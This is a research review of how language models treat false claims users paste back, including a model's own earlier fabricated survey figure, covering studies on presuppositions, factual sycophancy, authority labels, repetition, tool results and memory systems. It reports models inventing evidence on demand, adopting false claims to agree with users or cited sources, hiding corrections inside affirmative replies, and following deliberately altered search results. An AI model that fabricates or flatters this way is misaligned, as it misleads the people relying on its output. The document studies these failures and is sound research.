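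Osler doubts that better fact-checking will solve the problem, because a chatbot cannot verify most of what people tell it about their own lives. That objection is weaker for the backup figure. A real survey would probably have left a public trace, so a model with a search tool could at least check for one.

### How often AI text goes back in

People move a lot of text between chatbots and other programs. *LLM-for-X* (2024) described frequent copying in both directions and offered a tool that inserts a model's reply straight into the user's document. But no one has measured how often people paste earlier AI output into a new session.

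Public chat logs can't supply the missing data. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* searched two large collections of real conversations for opening messages that combine a text with the user's own request, and found 20,348 likely examples. Two reviewers agreed that more than 90 in a random sample of 100 fit the description. But the collections don't record which words a user pasted or whether a model wrote them.

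A company that stores its users' conversations could roughly count how often people reuse its models' text by comparing their new messages with the models' earlier replies to them. This method would miss text from a competitor's chatbot and could miss heavily reworded lines like the one in the owner's notes. People may be most likely to forget where those reworded lines came from.

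## How models respond to false statements pasted by a user

When the owner pastes the notes on Thursday, the line about the survey no longer has the assistant label it had on Monday, so it looks like the owner's own material. The model's response to the line depends largely on what the owner asks for.

The owner could ask the model to check the claim ("Is it true that 62 percent of small firms have no backup policy?"), to use it ("Draft the introduction to my proposal from these notes"), or to answer a question that assumes the claim is true ("Why do 62 percent of small firms have no backup policy?"). Only the first request asks whether the claim is true. An introduction or an explanation can look complete without addressing that, so a model has to interrupt the task to object to the figure.

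### From checking a claim to writing it up

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested how much the phrasing of a request affects the accuracy of a model's reply, using about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five messages, from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming it. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza stands east of the Nile (it stands to the west). They counted a reply as accurate if it disagreed with a false claim or agreed with a true one. The table shows results for two of the models, both with reasoning switched on.

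| What the user does | Gemini 2.5 Pro, false claims | GPT-5 Mini, false claims | Gemini 2.5 Pro, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the claim is true | 84.0% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| Has heard the claim and wants to know more | 79.2% | 71.1% | 84.0% |
| Calls it widely accepted and asks for evidence | 76.4% | 66.7% | 86.1% |
| Mentions credible sources and asks for an article confirming it | 70.3% | 61.4% | 88.9% |
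| Demands a report confirming it | 58.8% | 63.3% | 91.4% |

The stronger messages made Gemini 2.5 Pro agree more often whether or not the claim was true, so its accuracy fell on false claims and rose on true ones. Reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. With reasoning off, the model rejected only 45.3 percent of the false claims when the user demanded a report.

Across the five messages, the user sounds more certain as the task moves from answering to writing. On Thursday, the owner asks for writing but doesn't insist that the figure is right, so that request has no exact equivalent in the table. Both models also have successors.

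Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two open models had supported a false claim. In about 12 percent, the model had made up evidence, almost always after a request for an article or report. This resembles snowballing, except that the first false statement came from the user. A user who pastes one fabrication and asks for a persuasive introduction could therefore receive several new fabrications.

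### Why usable claims get less scrutiny

A pasted claim also gives the model information it can use in its answer, which seems to make the model less likely to object. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added unsupported premises to school word problems. One question began, "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", and asked for a total in dollars. The model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the added premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42 without comment, although the original problem gave no price.

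Replies from four open models mentioned the missing information 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise was usable. For the largest model, Gemma-4-26B, the share of replies that did so fell from 90.7 to 78.7 percent when the premise concerned a person in the problem. In a related test with reading passages, replies sometimes attributed the invented premise to the passage, so anyone who read only the reply would think the claim had a source.

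Accepting the $3 isn't necessarily a mistake. Madiraju notes that people normally go along with an assumption someone else introduces, and the models had no instructions to reject premises from outside the problem. A model given the owner's notes is in much the same position, though the owner doesn't mean to assume anything. The notes already supply the striking figure an opening paragraph needs, so nothing is missing that might prompt the model to ask about the survey.

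### What a request to check can achieve

Users can ask the model to check pasted claims, or the software can add that request automatically each time. This helps only if the model can tell true claims from false ones, and the evidence that it can is mixed.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) took real questions from a Reddit forum, half of them with a false presupposition, and asked models directly whether each question was sound. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the flawed ones 0.84, so it approved nearly everything. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found the opposite tendency when models judged single presuppositions from questions about cancer. Gemini 3 Flash, with web search and without reasoning, rejected 96 percent of the false presuppositions but accepted only 31 percent of the true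 ones. When the presuppositions concerned simpler facts about named people and things, it accepted 76.3 percent of the true ones and still rejected 93.7 percent of the false ones.

Wrongly rejecting true claims is costly because most questions contain no false presupposition. Wang and colleagues labeled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found one in about 13 of them. They used that share to estimate how well each method would do in practice:

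expected score = 0.13 × V_F + 0.87 × V_T

V_F is a method's average score on questions with a false presupposition, and V_T is its average on the rest, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose about 13% of questions have a false presupposition, and an added check raises V_F from 2 to 4 but lowers V_T from 5 to 4. The expected score then falls from 4.61 to 4.00. The check would raise the expected score only if more than a third of the questions had a false presupposition. In the tests, answering the question directly scored higher than the methods designed to catch false presuppositions. The result could differ for notes full of unchecked chatbot output, where false claims may be more common.

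### A user's claim as evidence

Researchers call it factual sycophancy when a model adopts a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject. The usual explanation is that people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on those ratings teaches models to agree. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that this explanation overemphasizes pleasing the user. In-context updating means that a model changes its answer because of information in its context, which is often what it should do. They see factual sycophancy as a failure of this process, in which the model gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight.

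One study tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The researchers kept the questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a wrong option, the one that another model rated most plausible. The sentence attributed the wrong answer to the user, a friend or other acquaintance, an expert, a reference work, several sources that agreed, or a lookup tool.

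Models adopted wrong answers from all of these sources. They did so far more often from apparently credible sources than from the user, and more often from the user than from an acquaintance. Models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20 to 50 to 90 percent. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's, often by a large margin.

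The results for the lookup tool are the most relevant to pasting. An answer directly from the tool was among the most persuasive, but most models changed their answers nearly as much when the user only said that a tool had returned it, which the model can't verify. The word "survey" in the owner's notes also attributes the figure to a source, and it may give the figure more weight than "I think it's about 62 percent" would.

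Shapira and colleagues then tested whether models adapted their answers to whoever would read them. They told a model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they said that only correctness counted. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in each case. To check whether the models had ignored these instructions, the researchers also asked them who would receive the answer and gave them a points game in which the best choice depended on the audience.

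This is good evidence that the models also agreed when the user wasn't watching. The behavior could still have come from training on human ratings, because a model could learn a habit of agreeing with users that persists without one present.

### How far a claim should move a model

Bayes' rule gives an ideal for how much a claim should change an answer. Shapira and colleagues use it as a standard for comparison and don't assume that models follow it:

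new odds = old odds × (chance of the claim if it is true ÷ chance of the claim if the original answer is true)

On a question with ten options, a model might give its own answer, B, a probability of 80 percent and C a probability of 5 percent, so the odds of C against B are 1 to 16. A source that is right 90 percent of the time, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong options, is 81 times as likely to name C when C is right as when B is right. If that source names C, the odds become about 5 to 1 in favor of C, and the model should switch. If the source is right only 20 percent of the time, the ratio is 2.25 instead of 81, and the odds still favor B by about 7 to 1.

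By the same rule, a model's own guess should have no effect when a user pastes it back. Monday's 62 percent came from the model's existing probabilities, so the ratio is 1 and the figure adds no evidence about small firms. But the model can apply that ratio only if it can identify the source of the line, which the notes don't record. If the model treats the line as the owner's report of a real survey, it will give the figure far too much weight, even if it would weigh a real survey correctly.

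### The cost of making models resist users

Shapira and colleagues found that making models more skeptical of what users tell them has a drawback, since a skeptical model can also reject correct answers. They added questions that a model had first answered wrongly and had the user or a credible source supply the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of the correct answers from users and 27 percent of those from credible sources. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78 and 98 percent.

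Half of these suggestions were correct, so the 78 percent does not measure how often Sonnet 5 accepts falsehoods. The 21 percent is not purely a sign of good judgment either, because Opus 5 also left 73 percent of the credible suggestions unused, correct and incorrect combined.

The same thing happened when the researchers tried to make a given model less sycophantic. They used instructions that warned only about the user's claims and, for two small open models, a method that adjusts the model's internal activity. The models adopted the user's claims less often, but they also adopted claims from credible sources less often. Larger drops in one tended to accompany larger drops in the other, with a correlation of 0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones (1 would be perfect). The two drops weren't necessarily equal, so some methods may still reduce useful updating less than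 others.

To look for a shared cause, they searched the two open models for individual parameters that support sycophancy. For each parameter w, they estimated the effect of setting it to zero:

predicted change in loss = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

The loss ℓ is high when a response is improbable, so a positive result means removing the parameter should make the sycophantic response less likely. The researchers excluded the parameters that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set 1,000 of the models' several billion parameters to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed close to normal, but the models accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

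When the researchers repeated the search using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 parameters were the same. Two searches for sycophancy with different examples shared 70 to 85 percent of them. The two behaviors seem to depend partly on the same parameters, at least in these small models.

If the owner later discovers that the survey doesn't exist and tells the model, the correction is also an unsupported statement in a user message. A model that has become overly resistant to user claims may resist it too.

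### Corrections that users miss

Even when a model objects to a false statement, the user may not notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models false statements based on exam questions, in five languages. Some prompts asked whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms or study resources related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers. Models generally objected less often to the same statements when asked for resources than when asked whether they were true, although the gap was smaller for two Qwen 3.5 models. They also objected less to a statement from a textbook than to one from a friend.

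Models raised some objection in 65.3 percent of their replies to students and professors. In 29.4 percent of all these replies, they mixed an objection with praise or confirmation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1 percent of its replies. Mixed replies tended to begin with the affirmation. Replies averaged 46.7 lines, but the objections took up only two or three.

In a study with 300 crowdworkers, participants rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading replies to them. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, English speakers rated the statement as inaccurate only 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 28.7 percent after an indirect objection. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that first affirmed the statement and then objected indirectly had a significant effect. The participants hadn't chosen the topics,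 and the material was technical, so these percentages may not apply to people reading about their own business.

An objection is even easier to lose when the request is for a draft. If the model writes the paragraph and adds a note below it saying that it couldn't confirm the survey, the owner may copy the paragraph without the note.

*Pushback in a Haystack* also tried starting each reply with "Wait a minute". This made models object to false statements more often, in some cases as often as when the user asked for a verdict. Some models also objected to true statements more often.

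### Pasting a long history

Some users paste a whole earlier conversation or a long collection of notes. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) describes how such material can change a model's positions and reports that Grok 4 changed its stance on political questions after being "trained on" 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. In the underlying paper, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the model read the text in its context and its parameters didn't change, which is closer to pasting than to training.

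Geng and colleagues asked models a question, had them take part in a discussion or read material, and then asked the question again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases. This rose to 72.7 percent when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant information. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its position less often, in 24.9 and 27.2 percent of cases respectively.

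In the reading task, the models read works by or about political and historical figures, up to 80,000 words long, and answered 51 questions on issues such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its answer in 27.2 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5 percent. When the models did their own research on the same subjects, they changed their answers in 1.7 to 10.8 percent of cases, perhaps because the research software collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

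Hiding the sentences closest in meaning to each question did not consistently reduce the shift, so the general slant of the material may have mattered more than any particular passage. If so, deleting one false sentence may not be enough to clean up a long history. However, the experiment measured opinions on contested questions. A made-up percentage is much more specific, and deleting every copy of it might work.

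There is less evidence on factual errors in long histories. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models rely too heavily on their earlier replies, which carries errors and fabrications into later turns. It also found that 36.4 percent of turns in real conversations were largely self-contained, and that models often answered just as well with much less of the history. The replies in the study still had their assistant labels, so the result may not hold for pasted replies, but it suggests that users often gain little by pasting in a whole conversation.

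Long histories may also make models more agreeable. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 users and found that this context tended to make replies overly affirmative. User profiles had the largest effect, with a 45 percent increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An overly affirmative reply isn't necessarily false, but a model that readily affirms a user's plans seems less likely to question the figures they rely on.

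### Are errors easier to catch in a user's message?

These results seem to conflict with the blind spot, the finding that models correct an error more readily in a user's message than in their own reply. Much of the conflict comes from what each study compared. Tsui compared the same error in a user's message and in the model's own reply, whereas Shapira and colleagues compared a user's false claim with no claim at all. A model could do worst when the error is in its own reply, better when it is in the user's message, and best when it is absent. Pasting the false statement into a new session would then be better than continuing the old one, but it would still be better to leave the statement out.

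The errors also differ. A model can redo a faulty sum, but on Thursday it has no better figure for backup policies than the 62 percent. In the main experiments on factual sycophancy, the models gave the right answer first, then switched after the user's claim. The 62 percent was the model's own guess, so adopting it again isn't factual sycophancy in the strict sense. Even a model that never gave up a correct answer to please a user could put the invented survey in the owner's proposal.

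## How source labels and repetition make a false claim more persuasive

The owner's line for Thursday ends with "survey" in brackets. By then the 62 percent figure may also appear in the notes, an earlier draft and a summary of that draft, and the owner may paste all of them. The label and the extra copies add no evidence about small firms, but both can make a model more likely to accept the claim.

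### A note that claims verification

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions with two possible answers. They then repeated each question with a note above it that said "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the wrong option. The note didn't name the source, and nothing else in the prompt supported its claim.

Seven of the eight models switched to the wrong answer on between 45 percent (GPT-5.4) and 88 percent (Grok 4.20) of the questions they had first answered correctly. Qwen3.5, for example, first identified Ophelia as a moon of Uranus, but as a moon of Saturn when given the note. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched on only 0.6 percent of questions. Kumar and Chopra regard this as a real difference between models, since the same prompts worked on all the others. However, the 0.6 percent covers only the roughly 77 percent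 of Gemini's answers that their software could read.

Stronger wording had more effect. In all five open-weight models, the note changed the fewest answers when it said "One source suggests the answer might be" and the most when it cited a "verified source." Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time without a note, about 13 percent with the hedged note, 21 percent when the note "strongly suggested" the answer, and about 66 percent when it mentioned a verified source. The owner's "(survey)" is a weaker label than "verified source," and the experiment didn't test anything like it. But people probably drop hedges when they take notes, which would make a claim more persuasive to models as well as to themselves.

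Kumar and Chopra also had the user endorse the wrong answer, with the words "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". The table shows how many percentage points each endorsement added to the share of wrong answers for the five models with exact figures.

| Model | "Verified source" | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
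| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The gap was smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because "pretty sure" expresses less certainty than "verified". Still, Shapira and colleagues found that credible sources swayed models more than users did.

A false claim's plausibility matters as well as its label. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already consider plausible. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the web search results that 14 models received. The models adopted plausible wrong answers, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, in 68.0 percent of cases. They adopted invented names and implausible values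 in 36.9 percent of cases, and unrelated answers, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor, in 12.6 percent. A fabrication such as the 62 percent figure comes from the model's own probabilities, so the same model is likely to find it plausible when a user pastes it into a later session.

### Deference to sources and agreement with users

A model might follow a "verified source" for the same internal reason that it agrees with a user. If so, training that reduces one should also reduce the other. Kumar and Chopra tested this by changing the internal activity of open-weight models, much as Tsui did to study the blind spot.

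While a model processes text, its state at each point is a long list of numbers, h. Kumar and Chopra averaged these numbers over many prompts with the source note and over the same prompts without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction, v. They then removed that direction while the model answered new questions:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The product h · v measures how far the model's state h extends along the direction v, and the formula subtracts that much of v from h. For example, if the state had only two numbers, h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0) would give h′ = (0, 4). Kumar and Chopra found a second direction the same way, using prompts in which the user endorsed the wrong answer. The table shows how removing each direction changed the rate of wrong answers, in percentage points.

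| Model | Direction removed | When a source endorsed the answer | When the user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In all three models, removing the user direction left most of the deference to sources in place. A developer could therefore make a model less likely to agree with users while a pasted line that mentions a survey could still sway it. In OLMo-3.1, however, removing the source direction also reduced agreement with users, by slightly more than removing the user direction did.

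The two directions are also nearly parallel, with cosines between 0.90 and 0.995 (1 would mean they are identical). Kumar and Chopra suggest that both mostly reflect the presence of an endorsement, with a small remainder that depends on who gave it. They haven't isolated these parts, but the idea would fit the partial overlap that Shapira and colleagues found between the parameters behind the two behaviors.

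A second test supports the distinction. Kumar and Chopra left the prompt unchanged but shifted the model's activity on the words of a source's endorsement to look more like its activity on a user's. This closed 55 to 61 percent of the gap between the two kinds of endorsement in the same three models. The opposite shift made the models follow users more.

Two open-weight models didn't fit the pattern. In OLMo-2, removing a direction that represents the model's usual assistant persona reduced deference to sources by 70.1 points, compared with 65.9 for the source direction, so the experiment can't separate the two. Removing the persona direction changed almost nothing in the other three. Gemma-4 readily followed the notes, but none of the directions reliably controlled this behavior. The method couldn't be used on the commercial models because it needs access to a model's internal activity.

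Removing a direction is not yet a practical remedy. When Kumar and Chopra removed a related "authority" direction, Qwen3.5's rate of wrong answers fell from 42.7 to 5.2 percent, but GPT-OSS's fell only from 59.9 to 44.0 percent. They didn't test whether the models could still learn from a correct source. Some apparent corrections were also doubtful. For example, OLMo-3.1 still wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then added the correct year in a separate answer field, and the software counted this as correct.

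### Which sources models favor

The models in these experiments had usually known the right answer. The owner's model doesn't know it on Thursday, so its situation may be closer to the one in Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), *Whose Facts Win?*, where 13 open-weight models chose between two claims they couldn't check. Each model read two tables about the same fictional entity, such as a person or organization. The tables differed in one value, such as a birth date of October 15, 1986 in one and August 14, 1987 in the other. The models answered once without sources and once with an invented source above each table.

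source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to the value in table A, and the probabilities of the two options add up to 100 percent. Suppose the model gives table A's date, 1986, a probability of 50 percent when no sources are shown. If this rises to 62 percent when table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media user, the preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any leaning the model already had toward one date. Schuster and colleagues also showed the tables in both orders, because many models tend to pick the first or the second option regardless of content.

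All 13 models favored a claim with a source over one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers, while age, gender and academic titles had little effect.

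None of these sources existed, so a name like "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" was enough on its own to make a claim more persuasive. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models also prefer some real sources to others, and that these preferences are strong, particularly in large models, and similar across models. The same label might therefore also mislead a second model if the owner asked it about the survey.

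One of the smaller experiments by Schuster and colleagues approximates the effect of pasting by labeling one table "User" and the other "AI Assistant". Smaller models tended to choose the assistant's value and larger ones the user's, except for the Gemma models, which chose the user's at every size. A larger model may therefore give a fabrication somewhat more weight simply because it no longer carries the assistant label. However, these labels were headings above tables, and the actual roles in a chat could work differently.

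### When the same claim appears twice

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repetition could overcome these preferences. They set a government agency's table against a social media claim presented in three ways. The table below shows the average change in source preference compared with a single social media source.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
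| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 |
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.90 |
| One table credited to two users | 6.17 |

When the social media claim appeared in two tables, all 13 models favored it over the government's. A second copy from the same user had almost as much effect as one from a second user, even though it provided no new evidence. When two users shared one table, the models still preferred the government's claim. Their preferences depended mostly on repetition of the text and little on how many people supported the claim. Models could even prefer a claim without a source to one with a source if the unsourced claim appeared twice.

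Suppose the owner has also found a government statistic that puts the share at 40 percent. If the owner pastes the notes, the old draft and its summary, the invented figure appears three times and the official one once. Removing the extra copies before pasting would be a simple precaution.

The effect may be weaker with ordinary documents. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that repetition still influenced answers when the context contained documents on both sides, but less than when the model had only its own knowledge to weigh against the repeated claim. Adding more paraphrases of the same document soon made little difference, while distinct documents had more influence. Repeated news reports can mislead models in much the same way, according to *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026).

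Repetition can also affect a model when nothing contradicts the claim. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) adapted the illusory truth experiment for four small models. Each model played a social media user, read five feeds that all contained the same statement, then rated the truth of that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Repetition raised the rating by 1.01 points in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.98 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B, but had no significant effect in GPT-5-nano. Qwen also rated repeated statements as more important, by 1.18 points, so the effect in this model may come from general familiarity and have little to do with truth. Because the models were playing a person, they may also have been imitating how people respond to repetition.

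### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues first tried telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources, adding, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This reduced the effect, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources.

They then trained Gemma-3-4B using two copies of the model. The first copy stayed fixed and always saw each table once. The second saw the same tables, sometimes with one of them repeated, and learned to give the same probabilities as the first. Training minimized this loss:

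loss = 0.2 × D(fixed, trained without repetition) + 0.8 × D(fixed, trained with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained copy's probabilities are from the fixed copy's. The first term preserves the model's normal source preferences, and the second penalizes any change caused by a repeated table.

The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the repetition effect by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, when the choice was between a government source and no source. The model's preference for the government fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, which was 72.5 percent of its original size. When the choice was between government and social media, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1. The method worked for these types of sources even though the training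 had used only newspapers and private individuals.

This result is promising, but it comes from one small model and covers only tables and multiple-choice answers. Schuster and colleagues note that deleting the duplicates would also have worked in such a simple test, but duplicates are harder to identify in real document collections. The training also deliberately keeps the preference for official sources, so an invented government survey would still have an advantage.

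### Tool results and plain text

Software can add its own label, such as the record number on a saved note returned as a tool result. Bronder's color-code trials are part of three studies of whether presenting a false claim this way makes Claude Opus 5 more likely to adopt it. The table lists the control and every version that contained a false code.

| Study | Where the false code appeared | Trials in which the model adopted it |
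|---|---|---|
| First | Nowhere (control) | 0 of 24 |
| First | Earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 |
| First | Tool result | 14 of 24 |
| First | Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| Second | Earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 24 |
| Second | Tool result | 7 of 24 |
| Third | Tool result, announced in advance | 57 of 60 |
| Third | Plain text, announced in advance | 60 of 60 |

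The first two studies suggest, but don't establish, that a tool result carries special authority. The second was a planned repetition of the first study's main comparison, and chance alone would produce a difference of 7 to 0 in this direction only about once in 200 attempts. But the assistant's statement was a weak comparison because it had no more effect than leaving the claim out. The opening message had also told the model to retrieve a particular record, and only the tool result fit that instruction.

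Bronder's third study tested plain text more fairly. The first message told the model to inspect two records, one from the tool and one in plain text. Only one of them named the item in question. The model adopted the false code slightly more often from the plain text, so a claim doesn't need the format of a tool result to be persuasive. A simpler explanation for all three studies is that the model used whatever the task presented as a record to consult. The owner's request to draft an introduction "from these notes" presents the notes in much the same way.

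The third study doesn't prove that the two formats are equally persuasive. Adoption was already 100 percent with plain text, so it could not have been higher with the tool result. The tool result also always came first, because Anthropic's message format requires this.

Marking a record "unchecked" may have made the model more cautious overall. The model followed the ordinary record in 25 of 36 trials and the marked one in 18 of 36, abstaining in the rest, although a difference of this size could be chance. The marked version also added nine other fields and changed the order of the record, so "unchecked" may not have been the cause. When the record happened to be correct, the model used the ordinary version in 11 of 12 trials and the marked version in only 3. When the record was false, it adopted the code from the marked version once more than from the ordinary one. It makes more sense to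 combine the two kinds of trial, because the correct code never appeared in the conversation and the model had no way to tell them apart.

In the run with a checking tool, the model gave the correct answer in all 144 conversations. But the tool was free to use and always right, and the instructions invited the model to use it, which is more help than most users can expect.

All of these results come from one model and one artificial task, and the choice of color affected them. In the first study, the model adopted a false "sable" from the ordinary tool result in all eight trials but a false "amber" in only two of eight. Bronder also couldn't determine why the overall adoption rate for tool results halved between the first and second studies.

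Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false content as a tool result, as information from the user or under a heading for retrieved context. The models adopted false web search content in 75.4 percent of cases when it came as a tool result, 77.4 percent when it came from the user and 82.7 percent when it appeared under the heading. For document summaries by another model, the rates ranged from 36.7 to 39.0 percent. For arithmetic, the models adopted 40.2 percent of false results from a code tool but only 1.8 percent when the same numbers came from the user, perhaps because they then did the calculation themselves. The versions also differed in which tools the models could use, so the format may not be the only cause. An invented survey is more like a search result than a sum, which suggests that models would adopt it about as often when a user pastes it as when a search tool returns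 it.

Kumar and Chopra found a somewhat different effect of placement. Four open-weight models gave the wrong answer 83 to 98 percent of the time when the "verified source" note appeared with the question, but 41 to 70 percent when the same claim appeared in a retrieved document. It is therefore unclear whether a false claim is generally more persuasive when retrieved or when pasted.

Labels had much less effect in the search experiment than in Kumar and Chopra's. Yang and colleagues marked the altered results as low-reliability and told the models to take this into account, but adoption fell only from 75.4 to 70.3 percent. Naming Reuters, Reddit or X as the source made little difference. Labels may have mattered less because the false answer was already part of a detailed and plausible search result, whereas Kumar and Chopra's note offered only its claim of verification.

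Users would rarely have noticed a problem, because only 4.2 percent of the answers that adopted false content in the search and arithmetic tests included a warning. When two Qwen models gave the false result in arithmetic, they still mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88 to 96 percent of cases. Telling models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption from 40.2 to 30.4 percent in arithmetic and from 75.4 to 70.0 percent in search. The gain in search may have been small because another search could return the same false answer. Bronder's checking tool worked so well because it used a separate source that was always correct.

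## How memory systems store and reuse false statements

A memory feature can carry a false statement into later sessions without the user pasting it. Suppose the owner's assistant saves the entry "62% of small firms have no backup policy" after Monday's session. When the owner asks for an introduction on Thursday without pasting any notes, the figure is already in the context.

### From a conversation to an answer

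Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, divide the work of a memory system into four operations. Extraction picks out information from a conversation and saves it as entries. Updating changes or deletes old entries when the conversation brings something new. Retrieval finds the entries relevant to a new question, and answering gives them to a model, which writes the reply. In slightly simplified notation:

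M̂ = U(E(D))  R̂ = R(M̂, q)  ŷ = A(R̂, q)

D is the dialogue, including both the user's and the assistant's messages. E extracts entries from D and U updates them, which gives the memory M̂. R finds the entries R̂ relevant to the question q, and the model A uses them to write the answer ŷ.

The last formula doesn't contain D. On Thursday the model receives the question and the saved entries, but not the conversation in which the figure first appeared under the assistant label. If the extraction step didn't record that the figure came from the assistant, the model can't recover that information.

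Chen and colleagues scored extraction, updating and answering separately because a test that scores only the final answer can't show which operation failed. They left out retrieval because it rarely involves a model writing new text.

### False statements that enter during extraction

In one example, the assistant congratulates a user and recalls the support of two friends, Linda and Mark. The user thanks it and mentions "my friends Linda and Joseph", giving the right name without pointing out the error. The memory system then saves the assistant's mistaken name, Mark. In a later session, Mark would appear to be a name the user had given.

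To measure such errors, Chen and colleagues created 20 fictional users whose jobs, health and tastes change over the years, and generated long conversations between them and an assistant. The conversations contain 14,948 memory points (single pieces of information about a user) and come with 3,467 questions. The standard version has about 160,000 tokens per user, and a longer version adds unrelated dialogue to reach about a million.

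Some conversations also contain distractors, which are false statements that the assistant makes in passing and the user doesn't confirm, so they are the part of the test most like the fabrications this report describes. The table shows how six memory systems that developers can add to an assistant did on the standard version.

| System | Needed facts saved | Accuracy of saved entries | Distractors ignored | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
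|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 54.7% | 19.3% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 35.3% | 30.0% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% |

MemOS saved the most true information, but it also saved more than half of the distractors, including 71 percent of them on the longer version. Memobase ignored most distractors but also missed most of the true information. None of the five systems with extraction scores saved most of the true information while ignoring most of the distractors in either version.

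The ranking deserves some caution because several of the researchers also helped develop MemOS. GPT-4o did the scoring, and the conversations are synthetic, although human reviewers judged 95.7 percent of the material they checked to be correct.

A memory system can also save something that nobody said. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 entries that memory software had written from long conversations. After a wider search of the earlier conversation, they found that 78 of the 391 entries they could settle, or 20 percent, had no support in it or contradicted it. Almost half had appeared unsupported at first, often because the software had cited too few passages.

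Liu and Zhao then had three models check each entry before the system saved it. The models let through 59 to 90 percent of the unsupported entries, depending on the model and the method. In a controlled test, unsupported entries were harder to catch when they combined plausible facts from different parts of the history into a claim that the history didn't support. When the researchers made the check stricter by asking Gemma to confirm four additional true details for each valid entry, the share of valid entries it accepted fell from 93.3 to 2.6 percent.

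### How a guess becomes a flat statement

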